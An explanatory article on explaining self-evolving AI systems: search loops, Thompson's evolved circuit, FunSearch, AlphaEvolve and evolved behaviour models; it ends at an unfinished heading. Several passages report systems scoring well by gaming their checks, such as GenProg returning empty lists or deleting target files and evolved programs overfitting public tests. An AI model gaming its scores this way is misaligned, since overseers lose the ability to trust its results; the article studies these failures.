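# Explaining AI systems that evolve their own solutions

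## What self-evolving systems are and what explaining them means

A self-evolving system is an AI system that repeatedly changes its own weights, memory, tools or code, guided by a score and without a person approving each change. Explainable AI is research that tries to explain to people why AI systems produce the outputs they do. In the 1970s MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, could show a doctor which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, and the answer made sense because people had written the rules. A system that finds its own method has no such rules to show. People wrote the search procedure and the score, but the result may be a circuit, a way of playing chess or a page of code that nobody designed, and someone has to work out what it does.

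### The search loop

Nearly all of these systems run some version of one loop:

1. Make a variant of the current solution.
2. Score it.
3. Keep it if it scores better, otherwise throw it away.
4. Go back to step 1.

A delivery van with twenty stops can visit them in more than two billion billion orders, far too many to check. A program can instead start from a random order, swap two stops, and keep the new order if the total distance is shorter. After many thousands of swaps, the route is usually decent. It may cross a river only once, although the program contains no rule about rivers. If someone asks why the van goes to the bakery before the school, the search record shows only that the alternatives the program tried were longer.

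A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck on a route that no single swap improves, even though a much better route exists several swaps away. Practical searches therefore keep many candidates at once, or sometimes accept a worse one. Researchers call the score fitness in evolutionary computation and reward in reinforcement learning.

The loop has four main forms, which differ mostly in where the variants come from.

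**Evolutionary algorithms** keep a population of candidates. The program copies the fitter ones with small random changes (mutation), often combines parts of two parents (crossover), scores the offspring and repeats. A candidate can be anything a computer can copy and alter, such as a circuit layout, a formula or a neural network. NEAT, a method from 2002, adds units and connections to neural networks and selects among the results by performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes NEAT as a forerunner of today's agents.

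In **self-play reinforcement learning**, the candidate is a neural network that plays a game against copies of itself and is rewarded for winning. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from only the rules. The loop fits a little loosely here, because training calculates which small change to the network's numbers should improve play and makes that change, rather than generating random variants and discarding most of them. The opponent improves along with the player, so practice gets harder without anybody setting the difficulty.

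**Program search driven by a language model** replaces random mutation with informed guesses. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a modified one, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and good programs go back into the pool for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-improving systems had to search huge spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, and that natural language reduces the number of changes worth trying.

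**Agents that edit themselves** are the fourth form. A modern agent consists of a language model and a harness (Ren and colleagues call it a "scaffold"), which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model act. Self-editing agents revise themselves, including the parts that make the revisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is a coding agent that rewrites its own source code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003, a theoretical design that would adopt a change to itself only after proving that the change would raise its expected future reward. Practical agents cannot produce such proofs, so builders use test scores instead. Test scores are a much weaker guarantee, because a version can pass the tests for reasons that do not apply to other tasks.

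### A strict definition and a looser one

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) set three conditions, all of which an agent must meet to count as "self-evolving".

- **Directed.** Some score or other feedback steers the changes toward better performance. An agent that appends every conversation to a memory file does not qualify, because nothing separates the useful entries from the useless ones.
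- **Persistent.** The changes outlast the session and affect later behaviour.
- **Autonomous.** The agent's own process determines when to change and what to change, with no human approval at each step. People may still set limits in advance.

Ordinary ChatGPT meets none of the three conditions. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback, meets only the first two. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves the skills it writes as reusable code, meets all three.

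Lin and colleagues write the state of such an agent at step $t$ as

$$\theta_t = (M_t, C_t, T_t, W_t).$$

$M_t$ is the model, meaning its weights. $C_t$ is the text that conditions the model: prompts, stored memories, worked examples. $T_t$ is the set of tools and skills. $W_t$, a little confusingly, is not the weights but the architecture, which covers how the parts connect, in what order they run, and what rules govern further changes. The next version follows from

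$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step and $r_t$ is the feedback it received.

Suppose a coding agent fails a task because it submitted its work without running the tests. It might add "run the tests first" to its standing instructions, which changes $C$. It might write a script that runs the tests automatically, which changes $T$. It might rearrange itself so that a second copy of the model checks every answer, which changes $W$. Or it might train its model on past runs that went well, which changes $M$. All four could improve the score by the same amount, but explaining them is very different. The first leaves an English sentence that anyone can read, the second and third leave code, and the fourth leaves small changes to a very large number of weights. Ren and colleagues add that changes to the harness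 are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

Parts of the update rule $f$ can be inside $\theta$, although the notation suggests the two are separate. An agent that edits its architecture may therefore also edit the procedure it uses to make edits, and an explanation of how version 10 improves itself may be wrong for version 11.

Many systems of interest don't meet the strict definition. An evolved circuit, for example, does not determine when to evolve. A separate program runs the evolution, and the finished circuit doesn't change. The same is true of AlphaZero's trained network and of programs produced by AlphaEvolve. These are self-evolving only in the looser sense that the search and its product together found a solution no person supplied. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from "proto-evolution", such as a model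 improving over repeated rounds of feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and rebuilds itself with no human help. It describes full autonomy as an aspiration, not the current norm. The looser sense matters more for explanation, because the lack of a human designer is a problem at every point on that scale.

The AI company Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead". Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and no measured area was fully autonomous. Anthropic compiled these figures itself from its Slack messages and other internal records. The *Review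 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation group with access to private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Weights and activations

Much of what follows concerns neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each one by a **weight**, and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The final number is the unit's **activation**. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so this rule gives an activation of 0.

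Training changes a network's weights, which stay the same for every input once training stops. Activations last only while the network processes a particular input, and they vary with the input. So the weights are the result of the search, and the activations show how the network processed one input. Anyone who has the model can print all of these numbers, but a large language model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled.

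### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here is a statement or display meant to show a person why a system produced a given output or behaves as it does. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system works, and the word also refers to research on making systems easier to understand. People want quite different things when they ask for explanations or interpretability, and a good answer to one request can be useless for another.

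A chess player might ask why a program gave up its rook on move 23. The answer would be a **local** explanation, which covers a single decision. She might instead ask how the program weighs material against an attack on the king, which calls for a **global** explanation of the system's general behaviour. Local explanations are easier to produce, but also easier to generalize too far. An exposed king may account for this rook sacrifice even if the program doesn't generally give up rooks when kings are exposed. Global explanations of a system that is still evolving also go out of date. A correct description of $\theta_t$ remains correct for $\theta_{t+1}$ only if the update didn't change the relevant parts.

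A **post-hoc** explanation is made after training, for a system that nobody built to be understood. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules that a person can follow by hand. Designers of search procedures can do this too by limiting the search to small formulas or short programs, so that a person can at least read the winning solution.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models, saying that their explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones, which are added afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution against assuming this. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words more weight than others when it processes a text. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation because they could see which words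 received the most weight. Later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing, and that readable models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. That seems right, especially for evolved programs, because someone can read every line of one without understanding why it works.

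The most important distinction is between **faithfulness**, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, and **plausibility**, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that displays a heat map over its input text, highlighting the words that supposedly mattered most to its output. The map actually highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. A user soon finds the first kind of map convincing and the second kind silly, so she trusts the system when it is right and does better at her task. The explanations are useful, and plausible when the output is correct, but they are entirely unfaithful because the highlighted words have no connection with how the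 model reached its output.

The case is deliberately extreme, but the mechanism is ordinary. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are true. So an experiment in which people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness. Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the raters understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Raters can report only whether an explanation matches what they expected, which is a measure of plausibility.

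Judging an explanation by how natural it sounds is especially risky for systems that find their own solutions. Readers' expectations are some guide to how a hand-written program works, because a person with similar expectations wrote it. But an automated search need not arrive at a method people would expect, so the most natural-sounding explanation may describe how a human would have solved the problem rather than what the system does.

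Jacovi and Goldberg think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness from an explanation. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the inputs. A method might be faithful enough for sorting film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable only within a group of similar inputs.

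## Why solutions found by search are hard to explain

An engineer who designs a radio has to keep it understandable, because otherwise she could never finish it. She divides it into parts, gives each a function, limits how they affect one another, and reasons about one part at a time. A search changes something and checks the score, without reasoning about the design. If two designs score the same, the search has no basis for preferring the one that people can understand.

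A search tends to find whichever working solution is easier to reach by small changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, describes small two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive toward a light. A well-known hand-made design links each light sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot turns toward the light. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead, and others spun their way to it in loops. Watson and Ficici eventually worked out why. The hand-made design needs finely balanced connections, so very few of the possible settings produce it, while an enormous number produce spinning. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners.

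The spinning had an explanation, but it was unrelated to how easily a person could follow the result. Evolved programs also have a problem called bloat, in which they fill up with code that does nothing useful.

### Thompson's circuit

Search also uses any regularity that raises the score, including physical effects that a designer would take care to exclude. The classic example is an experiment that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported in 1996 in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*.

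Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Its input was a square wave, a signal that flips between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can time each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip.

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array, which is a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and computes a simple logical function, such as AND. Specifying all hundred cells takes 1,800 bits, about as much data as two sentences of English. Many people thought the task was impossible. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more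 than 200,000 times as long.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the voltage total for burst $t$, $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its average output differs a lot between the two tones. Because of the absolute value, either tone can be the one with the high voltage. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small quirks of the measurement gave these useless circuits some credit, and the search got stuck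 on them.

The program copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49, favouring high-ranked parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each string. Five thousand generations took two to three weeks. The best of the original 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts regardless of input. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,550 it produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". From about generation 4,100 it worked without any visible fault.

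The waveforms looked absurd because the cells are only approximately digital. They are made of transistors, which can take voltages between those for 0 and 1. Designers follow rules that let them ignore these intermediate voltages, but the score did not penalise breaking the rules, so the search produced an analog device from digital parts.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. First he traced the wires and removed everything with no path to the output, which was about half the circuit. Next, a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1, rescored the circuit, and kept the change if the score did not drop. Repeating this reduced the working circuit to 32 cells.

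Some of those 32 were cells that the wire-tracing had already ruled out. They had no connected path to the output, but holding them fixed made the circuit worse. One of them was critical, although its own output went nowhere. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The automatic procedure also made mistakes in one corner of the grid, where holding any single cell fixed did too little damage to measure but holding all of them fixed did noticeable damage. He had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to settle those cases.

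Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that occurred during the run. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flick briefly to the wrong voltage. Lehman and colleagues go further than these measurements when they write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the lab. When Thompson loaded the design onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

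A wiring diagram is normally a complete account of how a digital circuit works. For this circuit it left out some of the causes.

### What the later analysis explained

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), Thompson and Paul Layzell tried to find out how the circuit worked. They first treated it as if it were an ordinary digital circuit and drew its logic diagram, which had three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops that feed signals back to their own inputs. According to the diagram, whenever the circuit's input goes high, these loops break and every gate in A and B settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Measurements showed that the output, which comes from part C, didn't change during that time either.

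The circuit tells the tones apart by how long the input stays high, 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one, and it decides within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again. This was odd, because the pulse's length somehow affected the decision even though nothing in the circuit seemed to happen during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse, and a detector they built on the chip found no brief signals circulating. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips could tell the tones apart. They also traced the circuit's evolution back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, that ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor could not do this, even though the two had identical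 logic diagrams, so the diagram did not show what stored the pulse's length.

In the two researchers' account, a pulse leaves a physical trace in part A, which changes how A begins to oscillate when the pulse ends. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output, and the researchers understood this step well enough to simulate it. They could also explain why the unconnected cells matter. All of these cells are next to, or part of, the route that signals take from A to B and C, where timing is critical, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The researchers never identified the trace, but they ruled out several candidates, including the chip heating itself, and guessed that some stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging.

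An engineer deciding whether to use the circuit might care less about the trace than about whether the circuit will suddenly go wrong after a month. Thompson and Layzell could say that long-term misbehaviour is very unlikely, because the logic returns to the same settled state every time the input goes high.

### Unfamiliar designs and unfamiliar ideas

Engineers still use search to design circuits, now with neural networks to speed it up. In December 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton published a *Nature Communications* paper on a method for designing wireless chips. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, the evolutionary algorithm varies the shapes of antennas, filters and other structures, and a neural network predicts how each shape will transmit, reflect and radiate signals. The team manufactured a handful of the designs,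 and they worked. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the method produces in hours designs that would take people weeks. The shapes look random, and Sengupta says humans cannot really understand them. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, he adds that the structures "can work better".

This difficulty differs from Thompson's, whose circuit relied on an effect that no available model included. The Princeton method depends on predicting how each shape will behave, so engineers can know what a shape will do without being able to say which part does what, or which small change would ruin it. Sengupta's remark is an expert's impression and doesn't prove that patient analysis would fail. More such chips are likely. In August 2025, Princeton University announced in *Princeton will lead U.S. effort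 to design better chips for wireless communication* a $10 million project by government and industry, directed by Sengupta, to automate more of this design work.

An explanation also has to use ideas that its reader has. Nobody planned the spinning robots, but "it spins toward the light" is easy to understand. A system that teaches itself may instead divide up its problem in a way that people have no words for. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that the computations of chess engines such as AlphaZero do not map onto the concepts that human players use. If so, a translation into familiar chess terms would be easy to read but partly wrong. Experiments with grandmasters have begun to test whether people can learn the missing ideas.

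### High scores for the wrong reason

A system can get a high score without learning the task, even though learning it is the obvious explanation. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the system learned the task.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that a network had to learn the answer by eating things rather than inherit it. Some networks scored highly even though they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, and these networks did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward, without needing to identify the objects. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order. The incorrect explanation that the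 networks remembered which objects were poisonous would have fitted every score in the original experiment.

Programs that repair software have produced similar results. GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. For a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched some target files. One version deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. Someone who studied only a competitor's code would not find out why it scored so well, because the cause was in another program.

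People can also be too suspicious of evolved solutions. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for a signal-routing problem that seemed far too short to work. The experimenters expected a bug, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, all the outputs were correct. Part of the logic was in the order in which the software evaluated the rules. As with Thompson's unconnected cells, the description people were reading left out part of the mechanism.

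All of this makes explanation harder, but it is also a good reason to attempt one. According to *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024), one use of explanations is to show whether a solution solves the real problem or exploits a mistake in how the problem was stated. Such an explanation has to be based on how the solution works, because one inferred from the score will repeat the mistake.

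### Whether the opacity is inherent

Some writers think nobody can remove this opacity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls it intrinsic to the mathematical complexity of modern networks, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Inman Harvey, who worked with Thompson on evolved hardware, similarly said that people can't analyse how evolved robots work. *Discover* reports that Thompson disagreed.

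Solutions found by search can be hard to explain even when they are small. Thompson's circuit was tiny and he could read every one of its 1,800 bits, but it was hard to explain because it had no tidy division into parts and used physics that the bits did not describe. Two people partly overcame both obstacles after working on them for long enough. Other circuits were harder to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a set of evolved oscillators, circuits that produce a repeating signal, from an experiment by Layzell and Jon Bird. Later analysis often failed to explain even the ones that stayed within the intended rules.

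*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, which a particular user can't understand, from systems that are opaque in principle, which perhaps no human can understand. It puts nearly all systems trained on large datasets in both groups, on the grounds that they determined part of their own programs, not necessarily with human oversight. That reason seems insufficient, since physiologists can explain a good deal about how the heart pumps blood even though nobody designed it.

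Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, gives a definition that fits the evidence better. A process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. By that standard, Thompson's circuit was opaque to anyone who needed an answer within a week, but much less opaque three years later. Schliesser sets aside how much of this opacity comes from physical reality and how much from the effort of investigating. In Thompson's circuit, most of it seems to have come from the effort, though one physical effect remained hard to explain.

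People who set up a search can also make an explainable solution more likely by limiting the search to short formulas or programs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the search can also select for simplicity as well as accuracy. However, some problems have no simple solution that is accurate enough.

Another option is to explain what good solutions have in common. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) represents each solution as a row of values and looks for short patterns that go with high scores. The pattern 0\*\*1 covers every four-digit row that starts with 0 and ends with 1. The algorithm favors patterns that leave many positions open, have a high average score, and in which each fixed value is necessary to the rest. In a staffing problem, a pattern might show that certain employees do well together on one task. The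 method found useful patterns in standard benchmark problems with a reasonable amount of computation. But it takes the score as given, so if empty lists score well, it will report that empty lists are good.

Ordinary trained networks are also opaque, for some of the same reasons. Training reduces an error that does not favour weights a person can read, and networks pick up accidental patterns in their data. Evolution leaves fewer things fixed. The designers of an ordinary network choose how its units connect, while an evolutionary search may change the connections too, and in Thompson's case even the physical mechanism could vary. A system that keeps changing can also give a new answer to an old question, a problem that *Update Opacity* (2026) names in its title. Evolution does provide one unusual aid to explanation, a lineage of working ancestors. Ordinary training can save snapshots, but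 Thompson and Layzell could compare two neighbouring versions of a small circuit, only one of which responded to frequency.

AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems, which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West described in June 2026 as another source of opacity. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their view that these "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding" may improve performance while people's insight into the process shrinks. They think even partial understanding could help catch risks early, and don't ask anyone to understand every parameter. Anthropic says people still supervise such work in its own research.

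The concern is still reasonable, because in the older experiments the scoring rule was the only part of the loop that anyone could read. Thompson's rule fits on a single line, and when it rewarded useless circuits, he could see why and correct it. If one model writes the new versions and another judges them, explaining why a version won also requires explaining the model that judged it.

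## Evolved programs that people can read

One response to this problem is to evolve code or formulas instead of network weights, so that people can read the winning solution as well as the scoring rule. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, write that this can "guarantee interpretability". In their view, people will understand a model if evolution builds it from parts they understand, such as rules or decision trees. They also say that small decision trees count as interpretable because a person can follow every step. Size matters, since few people could say what a formula with 300 plus and minus signs does, even though everyone knows what each sign means.

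### Genetic programming and bloat

Genetic programming is evolution applied to formulas and programs, which it stores as trees. Suppose a factory has to decide which machine should handle the next operation on a job. One possible rule gives each machine the value

$$PT \times (WIQ + TRANT)$$

and picks the machine with the lowest value. $PT$ is the time the operation would take on that machine, $WIQ$ is the work already queued there, and $TRANT$ is the time needed to transport the job. In the tree for this formula, × is at the top, with $PT$ on one branch and + on the other, and + has $WIQ$ and $TRANT$ below it. That makes five nodes.

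Mutation replaces a random branch of a tree with a new one, so $PT$ might become $\max(PT, W)$, where $W$ is the importance of the job. Crossover swaps branches between two parent trees. Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) evolved factory rules this way in *EvoSpeak*. Each run had 100 trees and lasted 50 generations, and the trees combined 13 measurements of the factory using six operations. Crossover produced 80% of the new trees, mutation 15% and copying the other 5%. A simulation of 5,000 jobs on 10 machines scored each tree, for example by how long jobs took on average.

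Bloat makes trees like this grow as they evolve. One of the evolved formulas that Xu and his co-authors print contains the expression

$$\min(NPT, W) \times (NIQ - NIQ).$$

This expression is zero whatever the variables stand for, because $NIQ - NIQ$ is zero. The rules could use only measurements, not constants, so evolution used seven nodes to write 0. The expression appears twice in the formula. The formula adds the first copy to another term, which has no effect. It takes the smaller of the second copy and another quantity, which caps that quantity at zero, so deleting this copy would change the rule. A reader has to work out what each copy does before crossing it out.

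*Less is More* (Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues, 2022) attributes this growth partly to mutation and crossover, which replace or stack entire, often large, blocks of a tree. On SRBench, a benchmark for finding formulas that fit data, several algorithms produced formulas with more than 100 components on average. In the experience of Virgolin and colleagues, that is already too many for a person to interpret.

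### Making programs pay for their length

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for size from the score. Suppose program A scores 0.92 and has 40 nodes, while program B scores 0.90 and has 8. With a penalty of 0.001 per node,

$$A: 0.92 - 40 \times 0.001 = 0.880, \qquad B: 0.90 - 8 \times 0.001 = 0.892,$$

so the search keeps B. With any penalty below 0.000625 per node it would keep A instead. Someone has to decide how much performance a shorter program is worth, and the programs themselves don't settle that.

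Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024), in *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, offer users a gentler version that prefers the smaller tree only when two scores are equal, which would not have saved B. Strict limits can also discard pieces that would have become useful later. Xu and his co-authors capped tree depth at 8, which still allows more than 200 nodes.

Node count is also a crude measure of how hard a program is to understand. A long sum of separate terms may be easier to follow than a short formula that divides one difference by another. Virgolin and colleagues report that in their medical projects they needed several sessions with users to find out what the search should optimize. They recommend user studies to check whether people find the "simple" models easier to understand.

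### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, replaces random mutation with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists, each made up of $n$ digits that are 0, 1 or 2. No three different lists in the collection may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The aim is to make the collection as large as possible.

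Using only 0s and 1s always works, because any three different lists must disagree in some position, and the digits there add up to 1 or 2. In eight dimensions this gives $2^8 = 256$ lists out of 6,561, but much larger cap sets exist. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

FunSearch works as follows:

1. People write an evaluator, which scores a cap set by its size, and a program skeleton. The skeleton starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, and it starts out giving every list the same priority.
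2. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring those that score higher and are shorter.
3. It puts both programs into a prompt, in order of score, and the language model writes the next version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it is too slow or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score.
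5. Every so often, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch produced a program that builds a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code and saw that a list's priority depended partly on whether the same digit appeared at mirror-image positions, such as second from the start and second from the end. They simplified the program by hand and arrived at an explicit description of the 512 lists. The description resembles the Hill cap, a known set of 112 lists that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

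Reading the code was even more useful on a related problem. An admissible set is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, and better recipes show that cap sets grow faster as dimensions are added. FunSearch found a recipe with 12 coordinates that raised the proven lower bound on the long-run growth factor per dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The code treated the coordinates in four groups of three. The researchers checked the set itself and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They hadn't asked FunSearch for this symmetry, but knowing about it let them go considerably further than its first result.

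This is good evidence that reading evolved code can work, because the readers took a specific claim from the code, tested it on the set and then used it. However, the setup made their task easier. People had already written the skeleton, so only one short function was unfamiliar, and the sampling favoured short programs.

### AlphaEvolve's two modes

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop much like FunSearch's, except that AlphaEvolve also draws on a pool of prompts and stores only the top-ranked correct programs. AlphaEvolve can keep its program database varied by using either islands or MAP-Elites, which saves the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and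 the best long one.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. On average, setting up a problem took the team at most a few hours, although *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months refining what they asked for.

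The researchers ran AlphaEvolve in two ways. One was **generalizer mode**, in which it has to write one program that solves a problem at every size, and the program's score is an average over many sizes. When the researchers wanted a program they could interpret, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small sizes. Having less data seemed to encourage more basic ideas.

This mode led to a new paper by Tao on Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The challenge is to make them small. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyze. The mathematicians started from it, replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added some ideas from probability, and ended up with a better construction.

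In **search mode**, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution instead of programs that describe one. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. This is efficient because one slow call to a language model can start a search through millions of candidates. But Georgiev and colleagues say the resulting programs are hard for people to interpret. The final object often comes from a chain of specialized programs, each starting where the previous one stopped, so the last program shows only how the last improvement was made.

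People can still study the object itself. An object AlphaEvolve found in search mode, for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired another paper by Tao. Both modes produce ordinary code, so writing the answer in a programming language is not enough to make it readable. It matters more whether the score rewards a general pattern or a good result by any means.

Even a readable program may not have an idea behind every line. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. On mathematical problems, the typical winning program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. Adjusting constants was the most common type of edit, though changes to overall structure were more likely to raise the score. A program may use a constant such as 0.37 only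 because the other values the system tried scored lower. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues also used hidden tests to rescore some of the best programs that the systems had evolved for programming-contest problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their improvements on the public tests didn't carry over. Explaining one of those programs would, in part, mean explaining how it fits the public tests. More encouragingly, the winning programs for mathematical problems were typically only six edits away from the starting program, so anyone tracing how a program came about has few ancestors to read.

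### Evolved programs as theories of behaviour

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to describe players rather than to solve a problem. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. The bots followed patterns that players could notice and exploit. Four language models then played against the same 15 bots.

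AlphaEvolve evolved programs that predict a player's next move from earlier rounds. It scored them on how well they predicted and on Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand from the number of operations and values it contains. For each kind of player, many programs predicted about equally well, but some were much more complicated than others, so the researchers read the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best (random guessing scores 0.333).

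The program for humans tracks how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses two previous moves. Those three models won more often than people did. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its program tracks the opponent as simply as the program for humans does.

Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses that fit the data, and don't claim to have found the true mechanism. The programs are consistent with people counting moves while the stronger models look for sequences. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models of the opponent explain the higher win rates, and propose looking inside the language models for matching computations. Programs of this kind are surrogates, simpler models that people read in place of the original.

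Their caution seems right, particularly about people. The human program describes an average player. If different people look for different sequences, a program that only counts moves might fit the average best even though few individuals play that way. And when many programs fit almost equally well, choosing the simplest makes the result easier to read but doesn't show that the player is simple.

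### When a language model narrates the formula

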